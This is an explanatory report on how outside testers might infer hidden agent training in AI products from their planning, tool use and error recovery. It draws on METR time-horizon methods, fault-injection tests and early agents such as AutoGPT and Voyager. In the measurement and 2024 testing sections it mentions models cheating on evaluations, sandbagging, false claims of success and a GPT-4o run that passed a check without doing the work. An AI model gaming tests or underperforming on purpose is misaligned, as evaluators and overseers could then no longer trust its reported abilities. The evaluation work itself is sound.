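# Inferring hidden agent training from the abilities of released AI products

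## Why a product's abilities might reveal how it was trained

An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps, using software such as a web browser or a command line and reacting to the results. Some researchers would like developers to build AI tools instead, which answer questions or perform bounded tasks while people decide what to do with the output. If a government required this, someone would have to check whether developers complied. The developer knows what went into the training, but an outsider often has only the released product to examine.

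In a hypothetical case, a company sells a question-answering program and states that it never trained the underlying model to act on its own. A tester writes forty lines of code that run each command the model suggests and paste the output back into the conversation. The tester then gives the model a software project with a bug. For an hour, the model reads files, edits them and runs the project's tests. When one edit breaks another part of the program, the model reads the new error, undoes the edit and tries a different repair. By the end of the hour, the tests pass.

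The tester now knows that the product can do an hour of software work inside a simple loop, but it is much harder to tell how the company trained the model. The company may have secretly trained it on thousands of sessions like this one. Or the model may have learned enough from ordinary text and code that it needed only the forty-line loop to do the work.

### Proposals to limit developers to tools

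Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) make the most developed technical proposal in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They worry that a capable system with almost any goal has reason to keep itself running and gather power, because both help with the goal, and that nobody yet knows how to specify goals that prevent this. They divide agency into the range of actions open to a system, its pursuit of goals, and its intelligence, each a matter of degree. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would keep the intelligence, drop the goals, and limit the actions to stating how probable an answer is.

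*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) is a later version that turns the idea into a condition on training. The developer must never select or reward the model for what happens in the world after it answers. LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio helps to lead, says in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that if the larger system needs to search or use tools, separate code that people can audit does so.

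The physicist Aguirre (2025) relies more on law in *Keep the Future Human*. Besides caps on computing power, he proposes strict liability for systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. Developers would be liable for harm caused by these systems without anyone having to prove fault. A developer whose system lacks one of the three traits could claim a safe harbour. One of his examples is a capable, general system that is "passive" and largely incapable of independent action.

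Aguirre's scheme classifies a system by what it can do, and a product that needs only forty lines of code to repair software alone for an hour hardly looks passive, however its developer trained it. Under Bengio's scheme, the same hour of work shows a breach only if one can infer from the ability how the system was trained. Bengio and colleagues warn that a user could turn the Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do next, carrying out the answer and feeding back what happened. Aguirre also concedes in a footnote that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous.

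Developers also have an incentive to cheat by training agents in secret. The essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents have both an economic advantage over tools and an advantage in intelligence. If a person who approves each step accounts for half the time a process takes, even infinitely fast software can only double its speed, and the pressure to remove the person grows as the software improves. Agents should also give better answers, because a system that learns to choose actions can learn which data to study, how long to compute and when to consult an outside source.

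The second argument matters more for secret training, because a developer barred from selling agents could still train one to get better answers and sell it as a tool. The strength of this motive is debatable, since language models may get most of their intelligence from predicting a fixed body of text, with agent training adding a specialised skill. The commercial motive is easier to establish. AI companies are trying to make their systems agentic because users want it, as If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't AIs just tools?* points out.

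### Where agent data enters training

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts step by step. Developers usually train a model in stages, and they can include agent data at each stage.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across trillions of tokens of text and code, which produces the base model. Pretraining collections usually contain almost no records of agents at work, according to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026), which describes the practice at the chip company NVIDIA. One reason is that the record of one agent run, called a trajectory, can be far longer than the passages of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens that developers typically pretrain on. Another is that a model in pretraining normally learns to predict everything it reads, which in a trajectory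 would include tool output that it should read but doesn't need to imitate.

Mid-training comes next, with longer passages and a more selective mixture. NVIDIA's recipe uses passages of up to 256,000 tokens. Trajectories make up 10% of the mixture and come from a collection of over a million agent runs with 30 million tool calls. NVIDIA includes them to teach multi-step tool use, testing of changes and recovery from failure. The largest share, about 41%, consists of pull requests, which are changes that programmers proposed to a shared project, and the related discussion. The mixture also includes whole code repositories and the logs that software prints as it builds. Because these are not records of agents, a developer could honestly leave them out of a statement about agent training. But they show how a fault leads to a repair, and NVIDIA chose them because agents need that knowledge. Any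 rule against agent training would have to specify whether it covers such data.

The third stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates examples of good responses. An example can be a single answer or a whole trajectory, and *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes a collection that includes both. The trajectories often come from another model. For example, *Orchard* (2026), an open framework for training agents, starts by fine-tuning on trajectories from a teacher model.

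In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure rewards the better attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make the rewarded behaviour more likely. A developer can use it without training an agent, for example by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems or single replies that people like. It becomes agent training when the model acts in an environment that responds. *Orchard* runs 64 sandboxed computers at a time for this purpose, with the stated aim of teaching the model to recover from errors and look for other solutions.

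Whether a model was "trained as an agent" is a matter of degree. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026), the report on a small language model, states that agent data made up 5.7% of the tokens that the model learned to produce in the first part of supervised fine-tuning and 68.9% in the last part. A developer that had stopped after the first part might well have described its product as a reasoning model with a little tool use.

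Published comparisons suggest that an outsider could not estimate precisely how much agent training a model had received. Singhal and colleagues prepared three versions of one base model, one without mid-training, one with mid-training but no trajectories, and one with the full mixture. All three then received the same fine-tuning, which strongly emphasized agent work. On SWE-bench Verified, a test that uses real software faults, they solved 59.7%, 60.5% and 63.5% of the tasks, respectively. The trajectories account for most of the gain, but the gain is only a few points, and all three models had received agent training by the end. A second starting version of the same model, also without mid-training, scored 60.7% after the same fine-tuning. The researchers attribute the one-point difference between the two versions without mid-training to variation between runs.

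Other teams report effects of similar size. In *daVinci-Dev* (2026), a large model scored 56.5% when trained on trajectories only in fine-tuning and 57.8% when also trained on them in mid-training. *Youtu-LLM* (2025) reports an overall improvement of more than 6% from 340 billion tokens of agent-focused mid-training. A tester who sees only the finished product is very unlikely to be able to tell whether trajectories were used in one stage or both, but can realistically aim to distinguish a lot of agent training from none.

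### The model and its scaffold

The tester's forty lines are a scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, runs its actions and returns the results. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) describes an agent as a model inside such a loop. At each turn, the software collects an observation and retrieves any relevant memory, and the model proposes an action. The software then checks and executes the action, and the result becomes part of the next observation.

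Planning and error handling can sit on either side of this arrangement. Sang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pipelines*, give the two extremes a notation. Write π_θ for the model's policy, that is, the way a model with weights θ chooses its next output in a given situation. In a "pipeline-based" agent, hand-written logic shapes what the model produces, and the action is

a = f_pipeline(π_θ).

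In a "model-native" agent, the whole agent's policy is the model's policy (π_agent ≡ π_θ), because training has built planning and tool use into the model's weights. Most real products are only partly model-native.

The tester's loop is close to the second extreme. It contains no plan and no instructions for handling errors, so the decision to undo the bad edit came from the model. Suppose the tester had instead used a scaffold that splits every job into subtasks, repeats each failed command three times, and runs ten attempts in parallel before keeping one that passes the tests. The product might have finished sooner, but much of its apparent persistence would have come from the scaffold's programmer. Xu advises people to evaluate an agent as a system and not as a model. That is sound advice for a buyer, but someone who wants to learn about training needs to strip down the scaffold until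 the model has to do the work itself.

Finding an ability in a model does not show how the model acquired it. Bengio and colleagues note that a base model that has only learned to predict human text can pursue a goal if the scaffold states the goal in the prompt, because it then writes what a person with that goal would probably write. In 2023, hobbyists built scaffolds like this to run ordinary chat models in a loop. AutoGPT is the best-known example.

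### What an outsider can reach

How far a tester can separate model from scaffold depends on the access the developer allows.

A tester with only the app has to use the developer's website or phone program, where hidden instructions, filters and perhaps a search tool stand between the tester and the model. The tester can still run the agent loop by hand, copying each command into a terminal and pasting the output back, but this is too slow for more than a few trials. It also doesn't show whether the app's software is retrying failed steps unseen.

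A programming interface, or API, lets the tester's code send text to the model and receive its replies. The tester can then supply the instructions and the scaffold, and repeat a task hundreds of times. But the model still runs on the developer's machines, so the developer can replace it between tests, put extra software in front of it, or treat a known tester's account differently from a customer's.

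If the developer publishes the weights, the tester can run the model on separate hardware, where nothing changes unless the tester changes it. The tester can also read the probability the model assigns to each token and train the model further. Some developers also publish the base model, so the tester can compare the model before and after the later stages of training. However, weights do not come with a list of the training data, and companies generally keep the weights of their strongest commercial models private.

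### Comparing two hypotheses

The inference from ability to training is easiest to handle as a comparison. One hypothesis is that the developer's account of its training is true and complete. The other is that the developer also trained the model on agent work. The tester asks how probable the finding would be under each, and divides:

likelihood ratio = P(finding | agent training) ÷ P(finding | no agent training).

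Suppose, with invented numbers, that testers have given the same repair task to forty models whose training is public. Fifteen of the twenty models with agent training succeed, compared with three of the twenty without it. A success is therefore five times as probable if the developer trained agents as if it did not (0.75 ÷ 0.15 = 5). The ratio for a failure is about 0.3 (0.25 ÷ 0.85), so a failure is evidence that the developer did not train agents, though it is a little weaker than the evidence a success gives that it did.

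The new odds that the developer trained agents are the earlier odds multiplied by the ratio, so a ratio of 5 makes it five times as likely as not only if the earlier odds were even. Bengio and colleagues state the general rule in their account of how a Scientist AI should weigh theories, where a theory's weight is proportional to its prior probability times the likelihood of the data if the theory were true. Gwern's argument about commercial pressure belongs in the prior because it makes secret agent training more plausible for developers in general, and applies equally whether the product succeeded or failed at the task.

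The weak point of the calculation is the denominator. If the twenty models without agent training were smaller or older than the suspect product, they would fail more often for reasons unrelated to agent training, and the ratio would be too high. The numerator depends on the amount of agent training, which can range from a 5.7% share of one fine-tuning stage to months of reinforcement learning. A small amount may barely change the chance of success, so the ratio is meaningful only if the tester specifies how much agent training the product is suspected of having had.

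Three abilities are the natural candidates for such a test. Long-horizon planning means ordering the steps towards a goal and keeping to that goal over a long run. Reliable tool use means consistently choosing the right tool and calling it correctly. Autonomous error recovery means noticing that a step has failed and changing course without a person pointing out the failure.

Tool calling, planning and error recovery probably differ in how much they reveal about hidden agent training. A developer of a bounded product may have an honest reason to train tool calls, such as letting the product look up an exchange rate. Planning can come from training in reasoning. Sang and colleagues trace the shift to planning learned in a model's weights to o1, which OpenAI trained to reason using large-scale reinforcement learning. Error recovery looks more specific to agent work. A model that learns by imitating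 successful runs has little to guide it in situations the examples didn't cover, and Xu describes how small deviations then compound. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that fixed training examples were often not enough for error recovery or long tasks, so researchers turned to reinforcement learning.

Still, recovery is not specific to reinforcement learning. The developers of *Nanbeige4.2-3B* fine-tuned it on trajectories that included mistakes, but did not train it to produce the mistaken turns, so that it would learn the correction without the error. If the suspect product undoes its own bad edits, either reinforcement learning or this kind of fine-tuning could be the cause.

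## How to measure planning, tool use and error recovery in a product

To compare a suspect product with models of known training, a tester has to measure them all the same way. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, where the AI evaluation nonprofit METR publishes estimates for new models, gives a detailed public procedure. METR's software gives each model a set of tools, so a tester has to change some steps for a product that offers none.

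### Setting up the test

The tester first sets the level of access. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, for example, METR (2026) had ten business days of access through an API and used five tasks. The reference models should get the same access and the same limits on time and tokens. Otherwise, an app's hidden software could make the suspect product look better than reference models tested through a bare API.

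The next step is the scaffold. Many scaffolds rely on tool calling, in which the model returns a structured request that a program can execute. When METR (2026) re-estimated its older results in January, it left out GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 because they would have needed significant changes to the tool-calling scaffold.

A product without tool calling can still act through plain text, in a loop like the tester's forty-line program. In the instructions, the tester lists the available commands and asks the model to end each reply with one command between two fixed markers, so that the program can find it. The tester can include one example of the format but shouldn't tell the model to plan or to try something else after an error. The commands should run on an isolated computer. The run ends when the model writes an agreed word or reaches the limit on turns.

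METR chooses a scaffold for each model on a small development set of tasks, fixes any spurious failures, and then runs the model on a separate, larger test set. This keeps it from tuning the scaffold to the test tasks. A tester examining a suspect product would do well to run every model both in the common text format and in the scaffold that suits it best. The common format makes the comparison fair, and the other runs show how much that format understates each model's ability.

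A program should check the final result of each test task. The tasks should be private, because a model may have been trained on published tasks and their answers. When METR tests open-weight models, it looks for a hosting company that doesn't keep any data. If a tester has to use the suspect developer's own API, the developer may keep the tasks, so the tester should not reuse them.

METR runs each task six times independently, for about 1,000 runs in all, because a model's output is partly random and it may succeed on one run and fail on the next. Reviewers then read the trajectories that look suspicious. Someone investigating hidden training should also read those of ordinary successes, because a score doesn't show whether the model planned its steps or succeeded by chance.

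### Planning and the time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon, METR's measure of AI ability on long tasks. The researchers assembled 170 tasks, mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and had skilled professionals attempt most of them. A task's length is the geometric mean (an average on a logarithmic scale) of the times taken by people who completed it, though the researchers had to estimate the time for 21 tasks. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation counts as 9 minutes, writing a script to convert data from one format to another as 56 minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies as 8 hours.

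Each model then attempts the tasks, and every run counts as a success or a failure. The researchers fit a logistic curve, which falls in an S shape from near 1 for very short tasks to near 0 for very long ones:

p(success) = σ(β · (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)).

Here t is the human time for the task, and h and β are fitted for each model. When t equals h, the difference of the logarithms is zero and p is 0.5, so h is the 50% time horizon. The value of β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, h ÷ 4^(1/β).

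On METR's original tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to figures that tdo (2025) posted in *tdko's Shortform* when the model was released. With natural logarithms, those two points imply a β of about 0.8. The curve predicts that GPT-5 succeeds on about 66% of attempts at one-hour tasks and 26% at eight-hour tasks.

These averages combine very uneven results. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR also warns that the horizon measures a task's difficulty, not how long an agent can run. A product that works on a bug for an hour doesn't necessarily have a one-hour horizon, since a person might need ten minutes or a whole day for the same repair.

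The newest models have much longer estimated time horizons than GPT-5. METR released a harder set of tasks in November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

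Horizons this long are hard to measure. In May 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Its earlier estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the set had few very long tasks and that the human completion times for those tasks were more often guesses. The November set adds longer tasks, but Faisal reports that most of its human completion times are also estimates.

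The measure also favours work that a program can check. METR's new set includes some tasks that call for judgment, such as designing an evaluation of AI systems, but METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds that 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times longer than figures from work inside OpenAI and Google. A week-long horizon on METR's tasks is therefore a poor guide to what a product will do in an office.

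When investigating hidden training, how the product compares with its reference models matters more than its absolute figure, and some errors largely cancel in that comparison. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but would move every model's horizon the same way. Kwa and colleagues likewise note that errors are highly correlated between models, because a set of unusually easy tasks makes all of them look more capable.

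The choice of tasks can still change the comparison. METR's January re-estimate, which used new tasks and infrastructure, raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered those of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57%. The ratio of GPT-5's horizon to theirs therefore grew by a factor of between two and four, although the models had not changed.

Even on a fixed set of tasks, equal ratios between time horizons do not mean equal differences in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A suspect product with ten times the horizon of its reference model might be only slightly better if both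 horizons fall between 2 and 30 minutes, so the tester should publish success rates for each task alongside the horizons.

### Choosing and calling tools

Long tasks require more than planning. Kwa and colleagues attribute AI models' growing ability to complete them mainly to better reliability, adaptation to mistakes, reasoning and tool use, so a tester has to measure each of these separately.

The simplest score for tool use is the share of calls in a valid format, meaning they name an existing tool and supply its required arguments. The scaffold should log malformed calls before anything repairs them. A model can score perfectly on format and still call the wrong tool.

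Judging the choice of tool is harder because several tools may do the job. Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, builds an answer key from successful runs by other models. The consensus set C for a task contains every tool that more than half of those runs used. A run that used the set of tools T then scores

A = |T ∩ C| ÷ |T ∪ C|,

which is the number of tools in both sets divided by the number in either. If the consensus is search, read, edit and test, a run that used search, read, edit and email scores 3 ÷ 5, or 0.6.

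Lee applied this to Toolathlon, a benchmark in which 22 models each attempted 108 tasks three times, using 604 tools across 32 applications. When the same model both succeeded and failed at a task, its successful runs scored 0.06 higher on average. That difference is too small to judge individual runs, but the score could help compare models over many tasks. Lee also found that a call outside the consensus set raised the chance that the next call would be outside it too by 22.7 percentage points, and argues that such drift causes failures. But successful and failed runs differed measurably only in their later stages, so some models may have called unusual tools because their runs were already going wrong.

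Reliability needs a measure of its own. The usual one, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. The benchmark τ-bench introduced a stricter one, pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed. If a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each independent attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability 0.7, the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds (pass@4) is 99%, and the chance that all four succeed (pass^4) is 24%. A developer could advertise the first figure, even though the second is more relevant to a customer who needs the task done every day.

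Lee's data show the same gap across a whole benchmark. Of 2,286 model-task pairs with three complete runs, 286 succeeded every time, 515 sometimes and 1,485 never. This gives a pass@3 of 35%, a pass@1 of about 24% and a pass^3 of 12.5%.

A tester cannot calculate pass@3 and pass^3 from the average success rate alone. If every combination had succeeded with the same 24% probability, pass@3 would have been about 55% and pass^3 about 1%. The real results are closer together because models tend to succeed or fail consistently on a given task. The tester therefore has to run each task several times. If four of six runs succeed, for instance, 4 of the 20 possible sets of three runs contain only successes, so the estimated pass^3 for that task is 20%.

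### Separating planning from tool use

A product might plan well but write poor tool calls, perhaps because its developer never trained it on them. *PSE* (Cao and Liu, 2026) separates these abilities by dividing each turn of the agent loop into planning, which decides whether to search for tools, use one or finish; selection, which picks the tool; and execution, which fills in its arguments. Cao and Liu first gave all three jobs to Claude Opus 5.5. Then they gave one job at a time to a weaker model, Claude Haiku 5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5.5, and ran each combination once on 600 simulated business tasks.

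| Job given to the weaker model | Success with Haiku | Success with Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| None (Opus does all three) | 33% | 33% |
| Planning | 19% | 28% |
| Selection | 26% | 32% |
| Execution | 23% | 30% |

The paper's discussion says success falls from 29% to 15% when Haiku does the planning, which differs somewhat from the figures in its table. In both sets of figures, planning matters most, then execution, then selection. With a single run per task, each figure has a margin of error of about three or four points, so the evidence for a large planning effect is stronger than the evidence that planning matters more than execution.

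These results seem to conflict with those of Kwa and colleagues, who read the trajectories of 32 failed runs by OpenAI's o1 and attributed only 6 to poor planning or tool choice. But they counted another 16 separately, as giving up too early. Cao and Liu treat the decision to finish as part of planning, so by their definition most of o1's failures would be planning failures. A tester has to settle on a definition of planning before comparing figures from different studies.

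A tester could use the same design on a suspect product, with the product doing the planning and a reference model selecting the tools and writing the calls. If the product then did well, its earlier failures probably came from the call format. Cao and Liu's rules reduce the risk that the reference model does the planning itself, because the executing model cannot change the chosen tool and no other model repairs an invalid output.

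### Recovering from a planted fault

To test error recovery, the tester can introduce faults on purpose. The tester's software runs every command and returns every result, so it can falsely report that a file server has timed out, disable a tool that has a working substitute, or return last month's data without warning. In a software task, the tester can add a check that rejects the most obvious fix.

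To measure error recovery, the tester should first check that the product reliably completes the same task without the inserted fault. Otherwise, a failure might only mean that the task was too hard. Suppose the product succeeds on 108 of 120 runs without a fault and 54 of 120 runs with one. It has kept half of its success rate, and the tester can compare that proportion with those of the reference models. The tester should insert the fault at an event, such as the first time the model runs the project's tests, rather than at a fixed turn, because different runs can reach the same step at different turns.

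The final success rate misses much of what happened after the fault, so the tester should also count some events in the trajectories:

- A useful revision is a changed action that deals with the cause of the failure or brings the work closer to passing the check.
- A repeated action is the same call with the same arguments after the same error. One repeat is sensible after a timeout, so the count should start only when another attempt could not reasonably help.
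- A false claim of success is a final message reporting that the work is complete when the check still fails.

Counting how often models repeat failed actions can distinguish them sharply, even without planted faults. Kwa and colleagues found that repeating failed actions explained 12 of 31 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4, but only 2 of 32 by o1. The comparison is imperfect because o1 solved more tasks, so its failures came from harder ones. The improvement may also have come from o1's reasoning training rather than agent training.

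Silent faults are the hardest to handle because the model has to notice that something is wrong before it can respond. They also show whether the product checks its work without being prompted. A product that recovers from explicit error messages but accepts stale data may just be reacting to the word "error" in its input, which it could have learned to do from ordinary text about programming.

### What spoils a measurement

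A badly matched scaffold or too little elicitation lowers a product's score and can hide agent training. Leaked tasks and cheating raise the score and can make an honest developer appear to have concealed agent training.

When the scaffold doesn't suit the model, failures tend to come early and look alike. For example, the model writes a command outside the markers or waits for a reply that the software never sends. If a small change to the format greatly raises the score on the development tasks, the old score mostly measured how well the model handled the format.

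A scaffold can also help too much. When Cao and Liu gave the models a description of each domain's workflows and a library of the tools its tasks required, Haiku's success rate rose from 14% to 38%. Opus reached 33% without this help. A tester who wrote such instructions for the suspect product but not for the reference models would find a gap that did not come from training.

One sign of leaked tasks is that the product does much better on old tasks than on new ones of similar difficulty. Another is a trajectory in which it goes straight to the right line of code without having read the file. Kwa and colleagues used some of METR's internal code changes as a small set of tasks that models could not have seen. A tester can do the same, and can write a new variant of each task on which the product does suspiciously well.

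Cheating means satisfying the scoring program without doing the work, for instance by editing the tests or writing the expected answer into the code. Testers cannot detect it from the score alone. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag possible cases, then people review the flagged runs and correct the scores. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) states that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating. With a closed product, the tester may see only the model's actions and not its reasoning, so a second check that the model cannot read or change becomes more important.

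Too little elicitation is the hardest of these errors to rule out, because there may always be a better prompt that nobody has tried. One sign of it is that many runs end at the token limit, which METR checks for after each evaluation. Another is that the score keeps rising as the tester allows more turns or improves the instructions. The tester should continue until further effort barely raises the score, and should spend as much effort on the reference models as on the suspect product. Even then, the score shows only what these methods could elicit, and the developer may have designed the product to underperform.

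## What models did as agents before they were trained for it

The main evidence on how well models act without agent training comes from 2022 to 2024, when researchers and hobbyists connected ordinary language models to tools and ran them in loops. Those models completed short tasks and recovered from some errors, but they usually failed at tasks that took many steps.

### The ReAct loop and AutoGPT

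Many early agents used a loop from *ReAct* (2022). An agent normally chooses from a set A of actions that affect its surroundings, such as running a search or opening a cupboard in a text game. ReAct adds L, the space of language, so the model chooses from

Â = A ∪ L.

A choice from L is a "thought", which is free text that doesn't change the environment. For example, the model might write that the cupboard was empty and that it should try the drawer. The software adds the thought to the record that the model reads before choosing again.

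ReAct prompting needs no change to the model's weights. A person writes out solutions to a few similar problems, with a thought beside each action, and the model continues in the same style. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) argues that good performance in AlfWorld, a text game about household chores, came mostly from the close similarity between the examples and the task, not from mixing thoughts with actions. Even using synonyms in the examples could reduce performance. A ReAct score may therefore overstate what a model could do with only a list of commands and one example of the format.

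AutoGPT, which Toran Richards released on 30 March 2023, used no worked examples. The user entered a role and a few goals. The program prompted GPT-4, which OpenAI had released two weeks earlier, to reply in a fixed format with its reasoning, a plan, a criticism of the plan and one command. AutoGPT ran the command, such as a web search, a change to a file or a call to another copy of the model, and then prompted GPT-4 for the next one. A long run produced more text than GPT-4 could read at once, so the program stored earlier results and retrieved those that looked relevant.

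AutoGPT became known for repeating the same actions. One reason was that once an earlier attempt had dropped out of the prompt, the model had no record of it and could try it again. The goal could drop out in the same way if later prompts described only the current subtask. Another reason is probably next-token prediction itself, because a record that contains the same failed command three times makes a fourth more likely. The model's own judgment was also the only check on its progress.

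### Twelve tasks in 2023

Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, documented such failures in detail. At ARC Evals, which became METR, they studied whether language models could acquire resources and copy themselves to new computers. They built four agents, two from the released GPT-4, one from an earlier version of it and one from Anthropic's Claude. All four could run commands on a computer, and three could also browse the web and delegate subtasks to new copies of the model.

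Each of the four agents attempted 12 tasks once. The easiest was to find a password in a file system, and one of the hardest was to carry out a complete phishing attack on a student who had agreed to take part. Of the 48 runs, 9 completed the task and 3 completed part of it. All four agents found the password. The best agent completed four tasks, but no agent completed any of the eight harder ones.

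The best agent got into a loop, or kept repeating a failing command, in six of its eight failures. The researchers ran every model at temperature zero, which makes the software always pick the most probable next token, so no random variation could break a repetition. They suspected that the loops might depend on this setting, the scaffold and fine-tuning.

The phishing run, which lasted more than a hundred actions, shows how an agent could lose track of its goal. Early on, the agent asked a copy of itself to research the student but didn't mention the university, and the copy researched someone else with the same name. The agent used those results to write its email, built an unconvincing login page, and ended up repeatedly clicking the wrong element on a web host's site.

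The agents recovered from some errors, especially when the error message was informative. In one run, the Claude agent tried to stop a program, learned that the usual command wasn't installed, and looked for the program in the list of running processes instead. But it guessed the location of the program it was meant to restart and never checked. Since a chat model from early 2023 could already switch to another command after a clear error message, this ability is poor evidence of agent training.

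In the prompt for the GPT-4 agents, Kinniment and colleagues wrote that the model "has been fine-tuned to use this scaffolding", although they had done no fine-tuning. Presumably they hoped that the model would write what a competent agent would write. They also had to replace refusals by hand, for instance changing "I cannot complete this task" to a statement that the model would make a plan. In the phishing run, they did this for about 6% of the agent's actions. If they had counted refusals as failures, they would have measured the models' willingness as well as their ability.

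The released version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained further to be helpful and harmless, completed a few more tasks than the early version. The comparison is imperfect because the early version's scaffold had to fit a shorter context, but it suggests that training for ordinary conversation can improve a model's work as an agent.

### GAIA and the replication tests

The 12 tasks were too few to give precise success rates. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) is a larger test of 466 questions that are simple for people but laborious. One asks how many participants a government website lists for a particular clinical trial. Level 1 questions need at most one tool and about five steps, Level 2 questions need a mix of tools and roughly five to ten steps, and Level 3 questions can need any number of tools and steps.

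| System | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 13.0% | 5.5% | 0% |
| AutoGPT, using GPT-4 | 14.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4 with plugins | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% |
| People | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% |

Weighted by the number of questions at each level, GPT-4 correctly answered about 4% of the questions alone, 5% inside AutoGPT and 15% with plugins, add-ons for browsing, reading files or calculating. AutoGPT's autonomy added almost nothing overall. It raised GPT-4's score on the short questions but lowered it on the longer ones, where it got one of 245 right (0.4%). It took 7.6 minutes on average to answer a Level 1 question, compared with about 40 seconds for GPT-4 with plugins.

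A person chose the most suitable plugins for each question, which gave GPT-4 a great advantage. Mialon and colleagues therefore call the result an "oracle" estimate. It shows what GPT-4 could do when someone else had made part of the plan. Even so, GPT-4 with plugins sometimes went back a step or refined a search that had returned poor results. In one example, the model searched for the colour of an "object" at the end of *Goldfinger*, learned that the object was a parachute, and searched again with that word.

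Later systems have scored far higher. In February 2025, OpenAI reported that deep research, a browsing agent it had trained with reinforcement learning, answered about 67% of GAIA's questions on a single attempt. Its underlying model was also much stronger than GPT-4, so one cannot credit the whole rise to agent training. Recent scores are also hard to compare with those from 2023. Mialon and colleagues expected the test to decay as answers leaked into training data and web pages disappeared.

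OpenAI ran its own autonomy tests on GPT-4o, a model from May 2024. It succeeded in none of 100 trials on tasks related to copying itself and acquiring resources, according to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). One task was to load an open-source language model onto a rented server and make it available to other programs. GPT-4o often managed single steps, such as creating a login key, but then spent a long time on simple mistakes. A few runs passed the automatic check without doing the work. In one, the agent started a server that looked right from outside but never used a language model to produce its replies.

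A score of zero gives little information about a model's ability on easier tasks. The same GPT-4o solved 19% of the bug-fixing tasks in SWE-bench on a single attempt, using the best post-training and public scaffolds that OpenAI had at the time. A tester who used only the replication tasks would conclude that models like GPT-4o cannot act as agents, and might then treat ordinary bug-fixing ability as a sign of secret training.

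### Voyager's success in Minecraft

The same model could do much more with a better scaffold. In May 2023, Guanzhi Wang and colleagues released Voyager, an agent that used GPT-4, with its weights unchanged, to play the video game Minecraft. GPT-4 wrote short programs that controlled the character. Hu and colleagues cite Voyager as an example of an agent that kept acquiring and refining skills through prompting.

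Voyager's scaffold dealt with the weaknesses that had stopped AutoGPT. One prompt asked GPT-4 to propose a next task that suited what the character already had, so the model never had to keep track of a long plan. The software saved every working program in a library and later retrieved programs by description. After each attempt, it gave GPT-4 the game's feedback and any program errors, and a separate call to GPT-4 judged whether the task was complete. If it wasn't, GPT-4 revised the program.

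The researchers then removed parts of the scaffold. The agent found 93% fewer different items when its tasks came in random order, and 73% fewer without the separate judgment of success. The model also mattered. The agent found 5.7 times as many different items when GPT-4 wrote the programs as when GPT-3.5 did.

Much of what looked like hours of persistent play was therefore a series of short programming tasks that the scaffold put in order. Minecraft also suits a language model unusually well, because players have written at length online about its recipes and tools.

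### Time horizons from GPT-2 to GPT-4o

Unlike these tests, METR's time horizons cover enough models to show, at least roughly, how agent ability changed from one generation to the next. The table gives METR's figures as of June 2025.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 2.4 seconds | 0.1 to 7.7 seconds |
| davinci-002, in place of GPT-3 (2020) | 9 seconds | 4 to 15 seconds |
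| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, in place of GPT-3.5 (2022) | 36 seconds | 14 to 58 seconds |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 2.5 to 10.3 minutes |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.2 minutes | 4.4 to 18.1 minutes |

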